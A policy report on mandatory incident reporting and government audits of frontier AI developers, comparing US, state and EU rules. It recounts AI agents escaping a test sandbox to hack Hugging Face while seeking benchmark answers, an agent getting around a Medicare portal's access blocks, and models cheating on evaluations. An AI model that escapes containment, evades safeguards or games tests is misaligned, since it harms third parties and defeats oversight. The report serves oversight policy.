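# Mandatory incident reporting and white-box government audits of frontier AI

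## What governments can see inside an AI developer today

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Several laws define the group by whether a company's models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Governments learn most of what they know about these models from the companies themselves. Two legal instruments could change that. Mandatory incident reporting requires a developer to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong. A white-box government audit lets an examiner with state authority check the developer's claims by looking inside the model and the company.

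As of December 2026, the US federal government has no general requirement for incident reporting or white-box audits of frontier AI. It has a handful of voluntary arrangements, most of them made in 2026. An earlier binding duty lasted about a year.

### The information gap

A developer learns about its models long before anyone else does. Its staff know which versions they trained and dropped, which safety tests a model failed and what they changed before the next attempt, whether anyone has broken into the company's systems, and what their colleagues use unreleased models for (known as internal deployment). Outsiders get the finished product, usually through the same interface as any customer, and whatever the company publishes.

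Internal deployment has widened the gap between what AI developers do and what governments can see. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says today's frontier models write their own internal code, and advocates of regulation told AP that the systems now do more of the development work autonomously. That work happens before a release and may never lead to one, so a government that examines only products on the market will miss it.

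In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with software tools) had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. That summer, Anthropic also reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The affected companies might eventually have noticed something themselves. But if a model deceives its testers, or tries and fails to escape its test environment, the only traces may be in the developer's own logs.

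US law does little to make AI developers disclose problems they find internally. A September 2026 CNA explainer describes the rules that apply to companies generally. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. Each rule depends on a particular kind of harm or falsehood, so alarming behaviour discovered in testing may trigger none of them. Some states, including California and New York, have enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, but there is no equivalent federal statute.

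### Incidents, audits and four kinds of access

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or a safeguard or security measure failed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an agent might find working passwords for a hospital's servers during a test but happen not to use them. The categories overlap because a safeguard can fail without causing harm. Statutory definitions are narrower.

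An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by setting it a series of hacking exercises. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor would check, among other things, whether the developer ran the exercises it promised in its safety policy and whether anyone acted on the results. So far, the federal government has mostly obtained the chance to run evaluations.

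How much either can establish depends on access. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model will help a user break into a computer network.

- With black-box access she can send inputs and see only outputs, so she submits several thousand requests for attack code and counts how many the model fulfils.
- With grey-box access she also sees some intermediate information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and may find that a model which refused every request came close to complying with many of them.
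- With white-box access she can examine or alter the internals: the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and the gradients (which show how a small change would shift its output). She might retrain a copy briefly on hacking examples to see whether the refusals survive.
- With outside-the-box information she has records of how the developer built, tested, secured and used the model, and may discover from an internal test report that an earlier version had already broken into a practice network.

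*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) found that audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. It concluded that an audit's result can't be properly interpreted without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A report of "no dangerous behaviour found" could be based on an afternoon of prompting the model or a month of examining its weights.

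"White-box access" has no settled definition. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, whereas Bucknall, Chan and colleagues exclude methodology and code. A statute that granted "white-box access" without defining it would leave room for dispute over whether the auditor may read the code. This report uses the narrower definition, which covers only the model's internals.

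*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because black-box tests yield evidence about the specific system under audit, work whatever the model's design, and show how the system would behave in practice. It also argues that, leaving aside limits on resources, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Deeper scrutiny therefore puts trade secrets at greater risk.

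Incident reports and audits make up for each other's weaknesses. An incident gets reported only if somebody in the company notices it, recognises it as reportable and tells the government. A year without reports may mean that nothing happened, that nobody was looking, or that somebody decided to keep quiet. An auditor can tell these apart by checking whether the company's monitoring would have caught an event and by reading a sample of the logs. But an auditor sees the company over a limited period, and a developer can train a new model or change a safeguard the week after the audit ends. With incident reports, the government can learn of a failure while there is still time to contain it, and the next auditor can see where to look.

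### Federal access since 2023

The US government began by relying on voluntary commitments. In 2023, seven leading AI companies promised internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts, according to the text of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

In early 2024, the Commerce Department began to require developers whose models posed national-security risks to report key information, including safety test results, before public release. The requirement followed Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy. Axios, in *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, described the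 arrangement as the first formal programme of its kind between the government and some of the most powerful developers. The duty to report arose from developing a model rather than from an incident, so this was not an incident-reporting system. The public could not judge how widely the duty applied because a department spokesperson declined to name the companies it covered.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. A later order, whose text appears in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, instructed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the rescinded one. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but an executive order had created the duty under it, so ending the duty did not require a vote in Congress either.

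Voluntary testing proved more durable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publication of the tests and their results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this expansion and ties the government's renewed interest to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett,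 the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had sought 90 days, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government and the developer then choose together which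 partners get early access. The order may not be read as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

That wording limits the order in several ways. The 30-day window precedes release to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than public release, as some summaries wrongly say. If a developer intends to keep a model for its own use, there is no such release, so the window never opens. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the designation does not depend on a model's usefulness for making a biological weapon or its tendency to deceive its testers. The order also does not specify the kind of access, so a developer could comply by offering the same black-box interface that its customers use. Nor does the order require incident reporting. Its closest provision is a clearinghouse, also voluntary, that coordinates the search for software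 vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches but does not cover failures inside an AI developer.

The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It expected developers that do join to face closer questioning about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave), so the arrangement could reveal more than its text requires. Outsiders will have trouble finding out whether it does, because the government has kept the resulting framework confidential.

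On 12 June, according to CSIS, the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This contrasts with the order issued ten days earlier, which let developers decide whether federal officials could examine their models.

The latest step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times describes the one-page document in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend), empower an internal team to check this monitoring, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all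 of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable and remained voluntary as of early December.

On paper, the accord goes further than the promises of 2023 because the outsider is to assess the company's controls as well as its models. But the reports go to the board committee, and the published accounts of the accord mention no requirement that a company or its auditor send findings to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* adds that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to. The signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement, but its chief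 executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord. Meta signed, but it is not among the five companies that CSIS lists as having testing agreements.

### The argument over compulsion

The argument for requiring AI developers to share information with governments has three premises: the information matters for public safety, companies have reasons to withhold it, and a voluntary system penalises companies that are candid. If all three are true, governments will not learn enough through voluntary disclosure.

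The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that the information matters. Other developers also run agents, and an early account of which control failed could help them check their own. But a reporting duty would protect people only if someone in government could understand the reports and act on them.

Disclosing a failure can delay a product, invite a lawsuit, frighten investors or teach a rival something, so companies have reasons to withhold it. They do sometimes disclose serious events, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell what share of serious events companies disclose because they can count only the ones they hear about.

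Voluntary disclosure can penalise candour. If two developers each suffer five safeguard failures in a year and only one publishes them, that developer looks worse to customers and senators. Silence doesn't reliably count against the other, because outsiders don't know whether it had any failures to disclose. Economists' standard argument that silence gets treated as bad news, so that everyone with something decent to show eventually discloses it, works when outsiders know there is something to disclose, as buyers know that a used car has a mileage. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of this penalty, provided that somebody checks that those reporting no failures had none.

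Opponents of compulsory reporting and audits cite the cost, the danger of premature rules and the power the state would gain. Industry groups objected to the 2024 duty because they said government review would slow innovation. That objection is stronger against a review that delays a release than against a report on a past event. An audit falls between the two, since it takes up the time of engineers and security staff even when it delays nothing. Laws that cover only the largest developers spare small firms most of the expense.

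The worry about premature rules has more merit. Executive Order 14409 left agencies to define its central term, "covered frontier model", and the accord's signatories have yet to agree on common standards. If a legislature wrote a specific test into law now, companies might have to keep running it long after it had stopped measuring anything useful. A duty to report facts carries less of this risk than a duty to pass a particular test. Waiting also has risks. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because their behaviour becomes harder to understand.

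Distrust of the state comes from both inside and outside government. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach" that would chill speech and innovation. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for attackers. On 9 September 2026, a coalition of 28 organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objected to the secrecy of the June framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that the government would gain the power to deny or restrict public access to new models, and that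 terms known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

The coalition did not oppose review itself. It complained about a voluntary scheme, which suggests that making a scheme voluntary does not by itself keep state power in check. A statute's terms would have to be public, and a company could challenge its use in court. But a statute would also remove developers' ability to refuse, which protects them under the June order.

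## Which events a developer must report

Three states, the European Union and the sponsors of two bills in Congress have each defined which events a frontier AI developer must report. The definitions differ most over whether someone must be hurt before the developer has to report.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53 (2025), applies to any company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later changes count towards the total. The company must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

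- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

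A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

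Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary, that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

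SB 53's injury requirements leave large gaps in what developers must report. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model and does nothing visible with them, the theft is not a critical safety incident until somebody is injured. Yet the thief can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't get the weights back. Similarly, if an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $400 million worth of a hospital chain's records without injuring anyone, the developer need not report it unless the agent also deceived the developer. The loss-of-control category requires an injury, and the catastrophic-risk category requires more than $1 billion in damage.

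Arnold and Llerena call this an exceptionally high bar for a basic, cheap reporting requirement. They argue that if developers report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it doesn't already know. That is slightly too strong. Officials might know that a chemical attack had killed 60 people without knowing that a frontier model had helped the attackers. They could learn this from the developer's logs, but only after the deaths.

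The state definition covers unreleased models. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, but its definition of an incident doesn't use that word, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Some earlier proposals covered only released systems. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, set out a mandatory regime for national-security threats that applied only after deployment.

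### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" if they have used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU. The European AI Office can grant waivers. A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing these requirements in August 2026.

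Kodama and Chen list the Code's types of serious incident: serious disruption to critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration (copying out) of a model's weights; a person's death; and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The silent theft that California's definition does not cover is therefore reportable in Europe. A single death that follows from a chatbot's bad medical advice is probably reportable there too. In California, a single death counts if it results from tampering with the weights or a loss of control, and bad advice involves neither.

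The EU AI Act may cover internal models less well. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exception covers a model it uses only in-house, to write code or to help train the next model. If regulators agreed, the reporting duty would not apply to the most capable models while developers kept them in-house.

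### Two wider definitions before Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the AI Incident Reporting Act (2026), which has the longest list of reportable events. The Commerce Secretary would choose the models it covers, using capability or other thresholds, so training compute alone need not decide the matter. No harm is necessary. A developer would have to report:

- behaviour expressing an attempt by the model to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have;
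- theft of weights, an attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success, or a model's own apparent attempt to copy weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate AI research, where the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
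- certain near misses;
- anything else that the Secretary adds by regulation.

The near-miss provision applies if one of the listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely to occur, could have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and failed to occur only because of something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as a third party's action, a user's lack of skill, or luck. An agent that found a hospital's passwords but did not use them could qualify. If the developer's monitoring system had stopped the agent, the provision would not apply.

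That limit excludes many routine events in which the defences worked, but it also excludes some useful warnings. For example, a malicious user might get past every safeguard except the last, which a rival company may not have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, uses a broader definition that covers any event that caused or could have caused harm.

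Moran's bill has a narrower exemption for test results than the state laws. The state laws exempt deception whenever it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Moran's bill exempts misbehaviour in such a test only if the test alone elicited it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. A developer whose model lies in such a test would therefore have to consider whether it might also lie when customers use it.

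The FRONTIER Act (2026) stays closer to the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has California's four categories but drops the injury conditions from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control is a critical safety incident. Its deception category is nearly word for word the same as California's. The bill does not include capabilities or failed attempts at theft, and it has no separate provision for near misses.

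| | State laws (enacted; New York's in effect from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | AI Incident Reporting Act (pending bill) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (pending bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations (California) | At least 10^25 training operations, deployed in the EU | Models that the Commerce Secretary designates | More than 10^26 training operations |
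| Harm required | Yes, except for deception | Yes, except for serious cybersecurity breaches | No | Only for catastrophic risks that materialise |
| Near misses | Only if they meet the deception test | Not among the listed types | Yes, if only factors unrelated to safeguards prevented harm | No separate category |
| Weight theft | Only with death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes, including credible attempts | Yes |
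| Loss of control | Only with death or bodily injury | Only through a listed harm or breach | Yes, including attempts by the model | Yes |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Uncertain for research and development | Covered | Covered |

### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software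 flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers, though outside investigators later described the motive somewhat differently. As far as anyone could tell in July, no human had told them to do this.

Before those investigators had reported, Arnold and Llerena asked whether the state laws would require OpenAI to disclose the breach. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so none of the categories that depend on harm apply. That leaves only the deception category, which has three elements.

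The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents certainly got around a control, since the sandbox existed to keep them off the internet. It is harder to say whether they deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which looks like cheating. But the agents may have just used every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The deception also has to be the means of subverting the controls, and a software exploit may defeat a control without deceiving anyone. If the agents presented stolen answers as their own work, they did so after leaving the sandbox.

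The behaviour must also fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, although OpenAI could argue in its defence that the breach happened during an evaluation. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment, and nobody seems to have designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. The answer depends on whether one describes the behaviour broadly as "hacking", which the test was meant to elicit, or more narrowly as "escaping the test to hack an outsider".

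Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They concede that autonomous hacking ability could make an agent's actions more serious, but so could most improvements in AI. An intrusion with modest losses falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's critics could reasonably reply that the element concerns risk, so it can't require that the damage has already happened. SB 53 lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. But the statute gives no baseline for "increased" risk. The breach probably qualifies if the comparison is with the previous generation of models. If the comparison is with what OpenAI already believed about these models, the company could answer that it ran the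 test because it knew they were good at hacking.

A prosecutor would need to prove all three elements, and each is uncertain. Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting was arguably not required. Even on the stricter reading, the developer would have had to submit only a short description of the event.

The incident would be easier to classify under the federal bills. Moran's list covers an agent that obtains unauthorised access to another company's systems, and his exemption for tests would not apply because this test was not designed to elicit an escape. The FRONTIER Act would cover the breach if leaving the sandbox amounts to a loss of control. In Europe, the incident would most naturally count as a serious cybersecurity breach, though the model's unreleased status leaves some doubt.

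### Knowing too much before reporting

Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the deception category is circular. Often only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer and whether its conduct reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. The category makes the duty to report depend on those conclusions, even though an incident report is meant to give the government the facts from which to start investigating.

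SB 53's procedure makes this worse. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", and the report must explain why the event qualifies as one. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it has discovered nothing reportable until its engineers determine whether the agents were concealing what they had done, and the law sets no deadline for determining that.

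There is a case for asking a developer to look into an event before filing a report. It holds the logs and can rerun the test, so it is in a far better position than the government to find out what happened. But the developer would prefer not to report, and it also decides whether the facts amount to deception. If it decides they don't, no official will ever see the evidence.

Both federal bills lower the standard of proof. Moran's applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable activity has occurred, and it directs the Commerce Secretary to write rules that let companies report with incomplete facts and add to them later. The FRONTIER Act's deadline begins when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. But for an incident to fall under that Act's deception category, the developer must still reasonably believe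 both that there was deception and that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act would still cover a case like Hugging Face through its separate category for loss of control.

### Other possible triggers

Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. They suggest that developers should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks: unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. None of the three triggers meets all the requirements of a workable one, which must avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports, leave little room for argument about its meaning, and give companies no reason to stop looking for problems.

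A test based on surprise would cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's researchers built the sandbox to keep the agents offline, and it is very unlikely that they expected an attack on another company. But an outsider can't easily verify what a developer expected. If one engineer had warned in an internal message that the sandbox probably leaked, the company could claim that it had foreseen the escape. Legislators could instead require developers to report whatever their written test plans or risk assessments did not anticipate. SB 53 already makes large developers publish how they manage the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. But such a rule would tempt companies to write plans that anticipate everything. Research also produces harmless surprises all the time, so the test would need a threshold of seriousness.

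A safeguard failure is easier to observe. A developer usually knows whether a sandbox kept an agent off the internet before it knows why, so the circularity problem mostly disappears. The main danger is over-reporting, because users regularly talk chatbots into answering questions they should refuse, and each success is a safeguard failure of a sort. Moran's list has the same problem, since it covers attempts to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access and sets no minimum severity for them. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Read literally, the bill might require developers to report many of those attempts to the federal government.

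The FRONTIER Act raises a similar worry about escapes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a non-lawyer, reads the bill's loss-of-control category as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. It argues that such reports would be frequent because nobody can make a networked environment truly secure. The post's reading of the category is plausible but not certain, because the bill doesn't define loss of control. Neither does the entry on critical safety incidents in the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). If a monitor shuts an agent down two seconds after it gets out, one could say that the developer lost control for two seconds, or that it never lost control because the monitor was part of the control.

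Capability thresholds would produce the earliest warnings. Under Moran's bill, a developer would have to report a model if its tests showed that the model could materially accelerate serious cyberattacks, even if the model had never attacked anyone. In the OpenAI case, such a report might have reached the government before the breach. Measurement is a weak point, however. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework, noted that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) or even cyber and biological capability. The framework would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop methods later with the companies being measured.

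This trigger also gives companies the strongest reason to avoid looking for what they would have to report. A sandbox escape may become public whether or not the developer wants it to, as happened when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon can go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law bases the duty to report on a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company benefits from assessing carelessly or not at all. A duty to report safeguard failures creates a milder version of this incentive, since a developer with no monitoring will detect few escapes.

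One answer is to set minimum testing and monitoring requirements, and another is to limit how the government uses reports. Moran's bill would stop courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still act on the information to prevent harm, and developers would still be liable where investigators could prove the case from independent evidence. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

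Over-reporting matters less when each report is short. Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers can use broad categories of reportable events when the reporting duties are light, and keep narrow ones for more burdensome disclosures. Developers could also put many events in a periodic filing and send fast individual reports only for the most severe. Under that approach, safeguard failure is the best basis for a reporting requirement, provided that the law names the safeguards it covers. Obvious candidates would be containment of agents under test, protection of weights and monitoring of internal use. Developers could report capabilities on a regular schedule, which would avoid arguments over exactly when a model crossed a threshold.

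Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrow authority to revise the list, because some events will stop being informative once people understand them. Leaving decisions to regulators risks delay. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and four years later the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Moran's bill runs the same risk because its reporting duty would cover no models until the Commerce Secretary had designated some. The FRONTIER Act is quicker because it puts its four categories in the statute, but its section on regulations, which deals with the form and procedure of reports, does not mention defining loss of control.

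### Where the definitions stand in December 2026

Neither federal bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027.

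Trahan's office said that the July version of the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company would have faced one definition of an incident, wider than the states' own, and the states could have lost the power to widen it further. The redraft would instead override only less stringent state laws.

California may use that power. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, had said on 10 November that the state would need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

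In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to report incidents involving dangerous hacking abilities, the failure of a critical safeguard, or loss of control of an autonomous agent. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit all three descriptions. But the framework is an outline rather than a bill, and a statute would have to define which safeguards are critical. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments" among the catastrophic risks that federal standards must address, which clearly includes escapes like the one at OpenAI.

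Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. Under a patchwork, a developer's lawyers might have to check the same sandbox escape against several definitions of a reportable incident while its engineers were still trying to contain it.

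Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in January, according to the National Law Review. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. A binding federal definition is less likely, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, can veto any bill that passes.

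## What a report contains, when it is due and who may read it

California, New York and the EU have each set a deadline for developers to report certain incidents to the government, and Representative Moran's bill would add a federal one. Every deadline runs from when the developer finds out about the incident, so none limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

### Deadlines and follow-up reports

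SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline when it takes effect in January 2027.

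The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to Kodama and Chen, developers have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send a further report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

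Moran's bill would give a developer seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. The Commerce Secretary could shorten that period and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, developers would also have to send supplemental reports as they learned more and took steps to reduce the risk.

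A first report written on a short deadline contains little detail. Three days after discovering that an agent has broken into somebody's server, engineers may know which server but not why the sandbox failed. The EU Code and Moran's bill address this by requiring later reports. California's 15-day deadline is late for a warning and often too early for a full explanation, and because amending the report is optional, the state may never get that explanation.

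The penalties for missing a deadline also differ. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so the maximum fine for one unreported incident is less than 0.2% of that year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face that fine. Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence, so a report that arrived 30 days late could cost $60 million.

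### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files as well as public ones. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

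After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of its models' misaligned activity and found the breach during that review. The company has said it learned of the breach only in August, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

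Suppose each deadline had applied and had required OpenAI to notify Australia. The table gives the last day OpenAI could have sent a first notice if it detected the breach at the very beginning or very end of August.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed | Notice due if detected on 1 August | Notice due if detected on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |
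| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | In force | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Pending bill | 7 days | 8 August | 7 September |

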